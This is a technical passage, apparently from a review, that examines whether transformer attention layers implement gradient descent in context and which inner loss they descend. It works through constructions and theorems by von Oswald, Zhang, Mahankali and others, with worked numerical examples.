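The starting weights need not be $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear attention layer whose starting weights $W_0$ are part of the trained parameters, and Shen and colleagues write out the layer's matrices with $W_0$ inside the value matrix. The value of a demonstration can then contain $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the residual with its sign reversed. This is consistent with causal order because $W_0$ exists before the prompt does.

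This is a good reply to the claim that attention cannot use errors at all, but the identity still fails because the query-side sum no longer acts as the starting weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the query token supplies no key or value. The part of the token reserved for the label already contains the starting prediction with its sign reversed, $-W_0 x$, and attention adds the correction to it.

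Applying this reply to a language model would require finding a predictor of the labels in its value matrices. Shen and colleagues doubt that pretrained models have the right weights. They calculate that the construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, whereas the share of near-zero entries in Meta's language model LLaMA is much lower. This is evidence against a literal copy of the construction, but not against an equivalent layer in other coordinates. Rotating all the token vectors would fill the matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the layer computes, and von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction.

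The prediction-dependent part of the step could also sit on the query's side. Expanding the squared-loss step gives

$$W_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,x_i^\top = W_0\Big(I - \eta \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big) + \eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top.$$

The last sum contains only labels, and the correction has become a change to the starting weights. If $W_0$ is itself a sum of outer products over the query's tokens, replacing each token's key $k_j$ with $k_j - \eta \sum_i k_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$ makes the same change. An earlier linear attention layer could replace the keys this way, because the query's tokens can attend to the demonstrations. In the example, the correction turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.2, -0.4)$, and adding the label update $(1.2, 0.4)$ gives $(1.4, 0)$, the same result as the residual rule.

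The causal-order argument shows only that the demonstrations' values are not errors of $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$. The head's total output could still equal the output of a squared-loss step from some other starting matrix. Whether a trained language model does anything like this is an empirical question, and the identity can't answer it because it holds either way.

### Residuals written by earlier layers

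A value vector is a projection of what the previous layers have written into the token. If those layers have already subtracted a prediction from the label, a layer that only reads the result will have an error as its value.

Von Oswald and colleagues show how this can happen in a stack of layers. Changing the weights by $\Delta W$ has the same effect on the squared loss as keeping the weights fixed and replacing each label $y_i$ with $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. Their layers therefore update the demonstrations as well as the query. In the worked example, the first layer replaces the labels 2 and 1 with 0.8 and $-0.6$. A second layer that treats these numbers as labels adds $(0.08, -0.24)$ to the weights, which gives combined weights of $(1.28, 0.16)$ and a loss of about 0.36. The loss does not return to 2.5 because the second layer applies the same rule as before to different input.

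That calculation lets every demonstration attend to every other one. With a causal mask, the first demonstration attends only to itself in the first layer and subtracts the prediction of the weights $(0.8, 0)$, which leaves 1.2. The second attends to both and still ends up with $-0.6$. The combined weights after two layers are $(1.44, 0.16)$ and the loss is about 0.34. This is slightly better than two ordinary gradient steps in this case, but the procedure is a different one, because the two errors come from different weights. (Sequence layers built on the delta rule go further and subtract a running prediction at every token within a single layer.)

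This reply is plausible for language models. When the model processes the word "positive" after a demonstration review, it has already computed a prediction for that word at the preceding token, and a later layer could compare the two. But that prediction is based on the earlier text, so the error would be relative to the prediction, not to $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$.

An attention layer's output in the forward pass depends only on the layers below it, while a fine-tuning gradient for the same layer also depends on the layers above it. Deutch and colleagues call this limit on the forward pass layer causality. A value vector in the middle of the network can't contain the error of the model's final answer on that token, because the network hasn't computed that answer yet, but it could contain the error of an intermediate prediction.

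Deutch and colleagues built a fine-tuning procedure on this idea. They convert each attention layer's output directly into a prediction of the next word, compute the cross-entropy of that prediction, and update each layer using only its own loss. The procedure shows that errors local to a layer are well defined, but it does not show that a forward pass computes them. They concede that a single attention layer could not plausibly compute the derivative of the softmax, which is part of their gradient.

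### Predictions that start near zero

If the starting predictions on the demonstrations are close to zero, the labels approximate the errors well. In the worked example, starting from $(0.1, 0)$, the residual rule reduces the loss from 2.21 to about 0.47, and the label rule reduces it to 0.49.

In small regression experiments, $W_0$ is often approximately zero. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the query token can then supply a key and a value too, and that their trained layers meet this condition when the attention weights start out small. The query is a single token whose label entry is zero, so with $W_0 = 0$ its value is also zero and it contributes no starting weights. A single step of such a layer is both a squared-loss step and a linear-loss step, so we cannot tell from its output on the query which description is right.

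Ren and Liu use this to redescribe the construction in terms of their own loss. With $W_0$ approximately zero, the values reduce to the labels and the loss becomes $-\frac1N \sum_i y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$. They then state that the true weights minimise this loss among all weights whose norm is no larger than theirs, which is not true in general. In the worked example the true weights are $(2,-1)$, but the loss under this constraint is lowest at about $(2.12, 0.71)$, which has the same norm and predicts 2.83 for an input whose label is 1. The minimiser points in the direction of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which matches the direction of the true weights when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, but not necessarily for other sets of demonstrations.

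Near-zero predictions are less plausible for a language model. The prediction of $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ for demonstration token $i$ is $\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)$, where $j$ runs over the query's tokens. This sum is near zero only if the query's keys are nearly orthogonal to those of the demonstrations or the terms cancel. But the query and the demonstrations share a template, so the same words appear in both, and the same word will often have a similar key.

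Dai and colleagues' accuracy figures also support this, though less directly. Without any demonstrations, their 1.3-billion-parameter model got between 66 and 73 percent right on the three tasks with two possible labels, and 46 percent on a news task with four, so it starts with some ability to predict the labels. However, these figures describe the whole network, and a single head could still start near zero in a network that does well.

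One can also make the starting prediction zero by definition. Treat $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\, q$ as a fixed offset, and let the learner be only the change in the weights, $W - W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$. The loss

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \big\lVert v_i - (W - W_{\mathrm{ZSL}})\,k_i \big\rVert^2$$

has the gradient $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ at $W = W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, whatever $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is. With a step size of 1, the attention update is therefore one step on a squared loss after all. The price is that this loss measures how well the change predicts the values on its own, not how well the updated weights do. In the worked example the change $(1.2, 0.4)$ has a loss of 0.5 by itself. Added to the starting weights $(1,0)$, it gives the loss of 1.3 in the last row of the table.

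## Constructions that descend squared loss

The attention identity holds for every choice of weights, so it can't determine which loss the implicit step descends. But some choices of weights make an attention layer's implicit update exactly one gradient step on squared error. The best-known construction is Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues.

### Proposition 1 step by step

Each demonstration is a single token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the input stacked on top of the label. The starting weights are $W_0$, and the loss is

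$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

In block form, with the first block for the input and the second for the label, the layer's matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I.$$

The projection $P$ multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it to the token.

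The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the label, so the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix writes zeros into the input slot and $W_0 x_i - y_i$ into the label slot. This is the residual with its sign reversed. The layer therefore leaves every input alone and adds to the label slot of token $j$

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) = -\Delta W x_j, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\,\nabla L(W_0).$$

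The layer takes the gradient step $\Delta W$, computes how much it changes the prediction for $x_j$, and subtracts that change from whatever the label slot contains.

The query's label slot starts with $-W_0 x$. After the layer it contains $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$, and multiplying by $-1$ at the end gives the prediction of the updated linear model. Because of the minus sign, the same attention head can remove the part of each demonstration's label that the model now predicts and add the corresponding change to the query's prediction.

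The label slot of demonstration $i$ now contains the changed target $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. If a second layer has the same matrices, its values are

$$W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,x_i - y_i,$$

which are the reversed residuals of the updated weights. The second layer thus takes a proper second step, even though no token ever stores $W_0 + \Delta W$.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, find it unnatural to describe the targets as changing, because machine learning normally keeps the true labels fixed and changes the predictions. They restate the result for $W_0 = 0$ by saying that the label slot after $l$ layers contains the residual $y_j - w^{(l)} x_j$, where $w^{(l)}$ are the weights after $l$ gradient steps.

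Their proof requires every demonstration to attend to every other one. With a causal mask, each position has its own weight vector. Ding and colleagues show that as layers are added, these vectors converge to the iterates of online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time, with a step size that never shrinks. This procedure need not approach the least-squares solution even with unlimited examples, though full attention among the demonstrations does reach it. So a deep causal stack with these weights uses squared-error residuals throughout but does not minimise the squared error over the whole prompt.

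### What the construction takes for granted

The input and its label have to share a token. In a language prompt they are in separate tokens, so an earlier layer would have to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that one attention layer can do this if the tokens also encode their positions. In their version, the input token copies the label from the token after it. In a causal model, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the label token would have to copy the input instead.

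The construction also requires the scores to be plain dot products. Trained models still learned well with the softmax and layer normalisation restored. After slight changes to the architecture, they also still resembled the construction, though less closely than models with linear attention did.

The starting weights $W_0$ appear in both the value matrix and the query's label slot. With a nonzero $W_0$, the outer training would have to find a single starting model that works for every prompt, and an earlier step would have to compute $-W_0 x$ for each query before the layer runs. Setting $W_0 = 0$ removes both requirements, and the experiments do this by giving the query the token $(x, 0)$.

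The inner model must also be linear in $x$, but passing the inputs through a feed-forward network $m$ first relaxes this restriction. The same attention layer then descends $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$. On sine waves with random amplitude and phase, trained transformers of this kind behaved much like an ordinary network whose last layer takes one gradient step on the 10 points in the prompt.

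### Whether training finds these weights

Suitable weights can exist without training finding them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task had 10 demonstrations, with 10-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and noiseless labels from a random linear function. Every training step used new tasks, and the outer loss was the squared error on the query. For comparison, they took the layer from Proposition 1 with $W_0 = 0$ and tuned its only free parameter, the learning rate, on 10,000 tasks.

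On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step and made nearly identical predictions. Its sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the test input, were also nearly identical. For a layer that is linear in the test input, the sensitivity is the implicit weight vector, so comparing sensitivities compares the predictions for every possible query on a task.

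Two layers can compute the same function with different weights, so the experimenters also compared the weights. Only the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and multiplying one product by a number while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After the experimenters corrected for this scaling, the trained products matched the construction, and a layer using the average of the trained and constructed products had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers.

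They then tested inputs from a wider or narrower range than in training, and larger or smaller target functions. The trained layer's loss rose together with that of the gradient step. On wider inputs both overshot, because a learning rate tuned for inputs between $-1$ and $1$ is too large for them. Failing together is better evidence that the layer implements the gradient step than doing well together would have been, because many good regression methods agree on familiar tasks but few break down in the same way.

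The last test applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly, but with each update multiplied by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps. This is evidence about the inner loss, because adding the same label-based update 50 times would have overshot enormously, so the demonstrations' label slots must have been shrinking towards residuals. The outer loss had never rewarded this shrinkage, which follows from the design because one set of matrices updates every token and the read-out reverses the sign.

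Deeper linear models did better than plain gradient descent. A two-layer model that used the same weights twice matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. This variant updates the labels as gradient descent does, but also multiplies the inputs by $I - \gamma X X^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $\gamma$ is one tuned number. The multiplication makes the remaining regression problem easier for gradient descent. A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer also matched GD++ when GD++ was given ten additional tuned parameters, but the model's weights could no longer be averaged with the construction's without raising the loss, so the evidence for these models comes from their behaviour and not their weights.

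The experiment closest to a real prompt placed inputs and labels in alternating tokens and trained two attention layers. The trained model's loss matched that of one gradient step, although two layers could in principle take two. Shortly before its performance jumped to this level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. The experimenters conclude that the first layer copies labels into the input tokens and the second takes the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as with each input and its label merged into one token, varied a lot between random seeds, and succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. The experimenters call these findings preliminary, but the results suggest that handling alternating tokens took up half the network's depth.

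### What the best single layer computes

Several groups have since proved what minimises the outer loss in this setting. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, and Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, characterise the best weights for one linear attention layer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, also prove that training reaches them. All three use squared error on the query as the outer loss and a label of zero in the query token. Their other assumptions differ:

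| Theorem | Inputs | Tasks | Weights the best layer applies to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Gaussian, covariance $\Lambda$ | linear, weights from $N(0, I)$, no noise | $A \cdot \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i$ |
| Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Gaussian, covariance $I$ | linear, weights from $N(0, I)$, noise | $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$ |
| Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Gaussian, covariance $\Lambda$ | linear, weights from $N(0, \Lambda^{-1})$, noise | $\eta\, \Lambda^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$ |
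| Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Gaussian, covariance $I$ | nonlinear, with rotation and sign symmetry, noise | $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | Gaussian, covariance $\Lambda$ | linear, weights from $N(0, I)$, no noise | $A \cdot \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i$, reached by training |

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt, and

$$A = \Big(\tfrac{n+1}{n}\,\Lambda + \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{trace}(\Lambda)\, I\Big)^{-1}.$$

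Multiplying a gradient by a matrix such as $A$ is called preconditioning. It allows longer steps in directions where the inputs vary little. With many demonstrations, $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, and one step gets close to the right answer. With few demonstrations, the trace term shortens the step, much like regularising a fit to scarce data.

"Optimal" here means the best that one linear attention layer can do, which can be rather poor. With 10 demonstrations, 10-dimensional inputs and $\Lambda = I$, the matrix $A$ is $\frac{10}{21} I$, and the expected squared error is about 5.2, compared with 10 for always predicting zero. Solving the ten equations given by the demonstrations exactly would bring the error to zero.

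The proof by Mahankali and colleagues explains where the gradient step comes from. They first show that the outer loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights, and it is the best possible predictor when the tasks and noise are Gaussian. The layer can't compute the ridge solution because that requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, and the layer can only combine products of pairs of entries from the same token. Flipping all the signs or rotating all the inputs leaves the distribution of tasks unchanged, so the closest the layer can get on average is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is the gradient step.

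Their third theorem covers labels generated by a random nonlinear function, such as a deep network with Gaussian weights in its first and last layers, provided that neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the function's sign changes its distribution. The best layer still computes one gradient descent step on the squared loss of a linear model, though the learning rate may differ. For example, if every label is the squared length of its input, with one random sign for the whole prompt, a linear model can't capture any of the relationship, and the formula gives a learning rate of zero, so the step has length zero.

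In all three of the paper's theorems, the values are the labels times a constant and the starting weights are zero, so the same formula is also a gradient step on the linear loss.

Zhang and colleagues study training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over all prompts. They prove that it reaches the global minimum even though the loss is non-convex. But they assume a starting point in which every block that is zero in the final solution is already zero, so the value matrix reads only labels and the key and query matrices compare only inputs. The theorem therefore proves that training finds the right preconditioner once inputs and labels have these roles. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues started from small weights without this structure, so they are better evidence that training also finds the roles.

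The layer of Zhang and colleagues also differs in sign from the one in Proposition 1. This has no effect with one layer but a large effect with two, so a layer that is optimal for a single step may not work when repeated. Zhang and colleagues read the prediction directly from the label slot, without the factor of $-1$, so their layer adds a demonstration's prediction to its label, whereas Proposition 1 subtracts it. With long prompts the labels would nearly double, and a second identical layer would use these inflated labels as its targets.

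Training also fixes the preconditioner $A$ in the weights, so a prompt can't change it. If the inputs in a new prompt, including the query, are twice as large as in training, $\frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i$ grows by a factor of four relative to the true weights. Because $A$ stays the same, the prediction is about four times too large. Zhang and colleagues found that training on prompts with varied input distributions didn't solve this problem in a single linear layer, although larger nonlinear transformers performed better.

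The theorems for several layers are weaker. Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights to the sparse pattern of Proposition 1 with $W_0 = 0$, and show that an $L$-layer model then takes $L$ preconditioned steps on the squared loss, whatever the remaining entries are. Within this family, they find the global minimum for two layers under further symmetry assumptions. For more layers they find critical points, where the gradient of the outer loss is zero but the loss may not be at its minimum. Since the restriction already guarantees squared loss, these results show which preconditioners work best, but not whether training without it would lead to another loss. Their analysis without the restriction is more informative, and one critical point in it gives a generalised form of GD++, the algorithm found earlier in the experiments.

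### Ridge regression and kernels

A transformer can also minimise a squared loss without taking gradient steps. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, constructed weights for gradient descent on linear models and also for ridge regression in closed form,

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are now the inputs, $y$ lists the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inverse is the difficult part. Their route to it is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which corrects an existing inverse each time a new example arrives. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) later gave a construction for ridge regression with an explicit bound on its error, and shows that the number of layers needed for near-optimal predictions grows only logarithmically.

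The construction for gradient descent by Akyürek and colleagues is more complicated than Proposition 1. It needs a chain of layers, including feed-forward networks, for one step with weight decay, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that training finds it. The experiments of Akyürek and colleagues compare predictions instead. Trained transformers matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data, and approached the Bayesian predictor as they became wider and deeper. This fits the proof of Mahankali and colleagues, in which minimizing the outer loss leads to the best predictor the model can implement, which for a single linear layer is one gradient step. On this reading, there is no particular reason to expect a deeper model to keep using gradient descent, and a match with ridge regression is little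 evidence of how the model computes its predictions.

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) gives a kernel version of the construction for nonlinear targets. The function $f$ starts at zero everywhere, and each layer takes one gradient step on the squared loss $\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$. The attention nonlinearity must match the kernel. Softmax attention comes close to meeting this condition but fails, because its normalising factor makes the similarity of $a$ to $b$ differ from that of $b$ to $a$.

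Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the labels come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose correlations are set by a kernel) and the attention uses the same kernel, the predictions approach the best possible ones as layers are added. In their experiments, accuracy was highest when the two kernels matched. This result can help in choosing an architecture, but it again links the squared loss to a particular design.

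### Tasks with a shared signal

In all these theorems the average task is zero, so the inner learner naturally starts at zero. This simplifies the mathematics but makes it hard to tell whether the values are labels or errors. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, study the more realistic case where each task's weights are Gaussian around a shared, fixed vector $\beta^*$, which the model can learn in training.

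A single linear attention layer can't use this knowledge properly. Its value matrix could contain $\beta^*$ and compute the residuals, as in Proposition 1, but the query token is $(x, 0)$, and nothing puts the starting prediction $\beta^* \cdot x$ into its label slot. The layer could output the correction but not the prediction to be corrected. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that its expected squared error exceeds that of a block with an additional linear feed-forward layer by at least

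$$\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\,\lVert \beta^* \rVert^2$$

for inputs with identity covariance, where $M$ is the number of demonstrations. The error of the larger block does not depend on $\beta^*$ at all.

They checked this on a small GPT-2 model with 6 layers, 20-dimensional inputs and 40 demonstrations. With $\beta^* = 0$, the loss was 0.003 with feed-forward layers and 0.024 without. When every entry of $\beta^*$ was 10, the loss was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without. A loss of 8.871 is still small next to the average squared label of about 2,000, so six layers of softmax attention made up for most of what the missing feed-forward layers would have contributed. With these numbers, the bound for one linear layer is about 32.5.

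The larger block can compute

$$\Big(\beta - \Gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\beta \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i\Big)\cdot x,$$

one preconditioned step on the squared loss from a learned starting point $\beta$, with preconditioner $\Gamma$. The attention layer doesn't form the residuals in this design. Its values are $(-x_i, y_i)$, and the feed-forward layer, which multiplies the result by the row $(\beta, 1)$, turns them into $y_i - \beta \cdot x_i$ afterwards. Anyone inspecting only the value vectors would find no errors there.

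Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that every block with the lowest possible outer loss is effectively an estimator of this form. This supports squared loss better than the theorems with zero mean can. By setting the input part of the values to zero, the same block could instead start from $\beta$ and add $\Gamma \frac1M \sum_i y_i x_i$, which uses labels instead of residuals, but the rule with residuals has a lower outer loss. The paper's proof that training succeeds is narrower, since it applies to gradient flow on $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ directly, and the weights of an actual block may behave differently.

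### From the linear loss to least squares

The 2026 version of *Learning without training* uses much the same device, choosing the weights so that the linear loss in its Proposition 2.6 gives a least-squares gradient. The attention is linear, each demonstration $(x_i, y_i)$ is its own value and has the key $(-\eta x_i, 0)$, and the query vector is $(x, 0)$. A single linear layer with weights $[\omega_0, -1]$ replaces the feed-forward network and produces the prediction.

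When demonstration $i$ joins the context, the attention output at the query changes by $-\eta\,(x_i \cdot x)\,(x_i, y_i)$. The row $[\omega_0, -1]$ turns this into

$$-\eta\,(\omega_0 \cdot x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x).$$

Without any context, the attention output is $(x, 0)$ and the prediction is $\omega_0 \cdot x$. Adding all the changes gives

$$\omega_0 \cdot x - \eta \sum_i (\omega_0 \cdot x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x),$$

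the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step from $\omega_0$ on half the sum of squared residuals. Every residual refers to $\omega_0$, because the update for each token is computed from the original weights. So although the linear loss changes with each token, the result is one step on the whole batch and not a pass through the examples one by one.

*Learning without training* presents this as an existence proof and describes an exact equivalence for general nonlinear architectures as apparently intractable. The squared loss comes from the weights and the token format, since Proposition 2.6 also holds without them. With other weights, transformers can descend other losses, including cross-entropy. If the last weight is 0 instead of $-1$, the update no longer depends on the labels. It descends $\frac12 \sum_i (\omega_0 \cdot x_i)^2$ and pulls every prediction towards zero. If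 the last weight is $+1$, the step fits the labels with their signs reversed. Splitting each demonstration into the tokens $(x_i, 0)$ and $(0, y_i)$, with the weights left at $[\omega_0, -1]$, has the same effect as setting the last weight to 0, because the key of a label token is zero and the query never receives the label.

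## Why a single step does not identify its loss

The update $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ is a gradient step on the linear loss from any starting weights. If the starting weights are zero, it is also the first gradient step on the squared loss and on most of the usual classification losses, including cross-entropy.

### Many losses with the same first step

Suppose a task has $C$ classes, and write each label $y_i$ as a one-hot vector, with a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. A linear model computes a score for each class, $Wx$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At $W_0 = 0$ every score is zero and every class has probability $1/C$. Leaving out the learning rate, the error signals for demonstration $i$ are

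$$\text{linear: } y_i, \qquad \text{squared: } y_i - 0 = y_i, \qquad \text{cross-entropy: } y_i - \tfrac1C \mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. After one step on the linear or squared loss, the scores for a query $x$ are $\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$. After one step on cross-entropy they are

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{C}\Big(\sum_i x_i \cdot x\Big)\mathbf 1.$$

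The extra term subtracts the same number from every class's score. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so all three losses lead to the same probabilities.

Take $x_1 = (1,0)$ from class A, $x_2 = (1,1)$ from class B, the query $(0,1)$ and $\eta = 1$. The linear and squared losses give the scores $(0, 1)$, and cross-entropy gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Both pairs of scores give class B a softmax probability of 73 percent.

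The gradient step $-\eta \sum_i \nabla \ell(W_0 x_i, y_i)\,x_i^\top$ depends on the loss $\ell$ only through its derivative at the starting predictions $W_0 x_i$. Two losses therefore give the same step, after a change of learning rate, if their derivatives at those predictions are proportional, with the same positive factor for every demonstration. The derivatives may also differ by anything the final read-out ignores, such as a multiple of $\mathbf 1$ before a softmax. If the steps must agree on every possible prompt, this condition is also necessary, because a prompt with one demonstration isolates the derivative for that demonstration.

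With two classes, labels of $\pm 1$ and a single score $s$, many losses have the form $\psi(ys)$. Their derivative with respect to $s$ at $s = 0$ is $y\,\psi'(0)$, so if $\psi'(0)$ is negative, a gradient step from zero weights is a positive multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$. The logistic, exponential, hinge, squared and unhinged losses all meet this condition.

A single step from zero can still rule out the usual loss for predicting counts, $e^s - ys$. The derivative of this loss at zero is $1 - y$, so its error signal is $y - 1$, and a demonstration with a count of 1 would contribute nothing to the step.

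### Trained classifiers and the cross-entropy step

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extended the regression results to classification. Its Proposition 3.1 states that a linear attention layer can take one gradient step on cross-entropy from $W_0 = 0$. The proof applies the calculation above to a layer whose scores are dot products between inputs and whose values copy the labels. Proposition 3.2 replaces the dot product with any kernel.

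Softmax attention is not a kernel, so they treat it separately. For inputs of length one, the layer can compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(c_\eta \sum_i y_i\, a_i(x)\Big), \qquad a_i(x) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot x/\sigma^2}}.$$

This equals one cross-entropy step with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, provided that the learning rate is

$$\eta(x) = \frac{c_\eta\, n\, e^{1/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot x/\sigma^2}},$$

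where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $c_\eta$ a constant. The rate is lower when many demonstrations lie close to the query. It comes from the softmax's normalising factor and, as with Ren and Liu's loss, one can move it to the read-out, where it sets how confident the answer is.

To test whether training leads to these solutions, they generated tasks by placing five class vectors at random on the unit sphere and labelling each input with the class of the nearest vector. Each prompt contained 100 labelled points, 20 from each class, and a query with zeros in place of its label. The inputs had five dimensions in the main experiments. They trained a single layer with one head and compared it with a gradient step whose learning rate was chosen to minimise cross-entropy over 10,000 prompts.

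The trained linear layer and the gradient step had similar losses, entropies and probabilities of the correct class on individual prompts, and the cosine similarity of their sensitivities approached 1. Softmax layers very closely matched the formula with the query-dependent rate, but a small gap remained with ten-dimensional inputs, and the experimenters attribute it to unfinished training. The main comparisons exclude some softmax layers that learned a different strategy, attending to the most distant demonstrations and ruling out their labels.

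In a further test, a kernel step with a fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the softmax layer but had a higher loss because it was less confident. In this task, crowded regions tend to contain several classes, so a rate that falls in crowded regions reduces confidence where the answer is harder. This convincingly explains what the normalising factor contributes.

The match is also good evidence that the linear layer computes $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, but it isn't evidence for cross-entropy over squared loss. Replacing the cross-entropy step with a squared-loss step on the one-hot labels, and passing the result through the same softmax, would leave every prediction in the comparison unchanged at every learning rate. Cross-entropy was the outer loss and the criterion for choosing the learning rate, but neither fact identifies the inner loss.

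Training can also remove the solution after the model has learned it. Dragutinović and colleagues added a feed-forward network and drew all training prompts from only 16 sets of class vectors. The model first learned to use the demonstrations, then gradually memorised the 16 labellings. Its attention weights resembled the construction when in-context accuracy peaked, but no longer did at the end of training.

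A theoretical result on classification has the same ambiguity. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, train a simplified linear transformer with the logistic or exponential loss as the outer loss. Its prediction is

$$\Big(\frac1N \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x,$$

and they remark that this has become a common toy model for both regression and classification. They fix the other parameters in advance, so the outer loss can influence only $W$. In their tasks each input is $y_i\mu$ plus noise, where $\mu$ is a vector that defines the task. The products $y_i x_i$ then average out to $\mu$, so the layer estimates a class mean, and one can explain why it works without any inner loss. When every $\mu$ lies in a shared $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, the trained layer needs a number of demonstrations roughly proportional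 to $k$, while any method that sees only the prompt needs a number proportional to $d$.

### Later steps on categorical data

The losses come apart at the second step. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, derive what a transformer has to compute to take several steps on cross-entropy. Each class $c$ has an embedding vector $w_c$, and its probability at input $x$ is proportional to $e^{w_c \cdot f(x)}$, where $f$ is the function to be learned. One gradient step changes $f(x)$ by

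$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \Big[w_{y_i} - \sum_c p_c(x_i)\, w_c\Big]\,\kappa(x_i, x),$$

with step size $\alpha$, kernel $\kappa$ and current probabilities $p_c$. The bracket contains the embedding of the right class minus the average embedding under the model's current prediction. If $f$ starts at zero, all classes are equally probable, and this average is the same for every demonstration. If the embeddings also average to zero, the bracket reduces to the label's own embedding.

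After the first step, the average depends on $f(x_i)$ through a softmax. In regression, the prediction to subtract is $f(x_i)$ itself, so attention layers alone can update the residuals. In classification they can't, so the design adds a cross-attention layer to each block. This layer uses $f(x_i)$ as the query and the class embeddings as both keys and values, so its softmax computes exactly the required average. A separate attention head first erases the old average. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses feed-forward layers for this in a similar design, which is closer to a standard transformer.

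In a synthetic test with 25 classes and 10 demonstrations per prompt, a trained model with two blocks reached the same accuracy and loss as two constructed steps. The trained model needed more than 25,000 training prompts, while the construction, which has few free parameters, needed fewer than 5,000. The match is stronger evidence for cross-entropy than a match with one layer would be, because the second step depends on the predicted probabilities. But the blocks already contained the cross-attention layer, so part of the match was built into the architecture. A theorem in the same paper shows that the construction is a stationary point of the outer loss, under symmetry assumptions and with the average computed exactly, but training could still end at a different one.

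The paper's language experiment is less informative about the loss because its model has a single layer. A single layer uses only the first step, in which the values are token embeddings and no predicted probability appears. The model, built on the construction with a feed-forward network added, wrote endings to children's stories that GPT-4o graded almost as highly as those of an ordinary single-layer transformer. It had about 8,000 attention parameters, compared with the transformer's 6 million.

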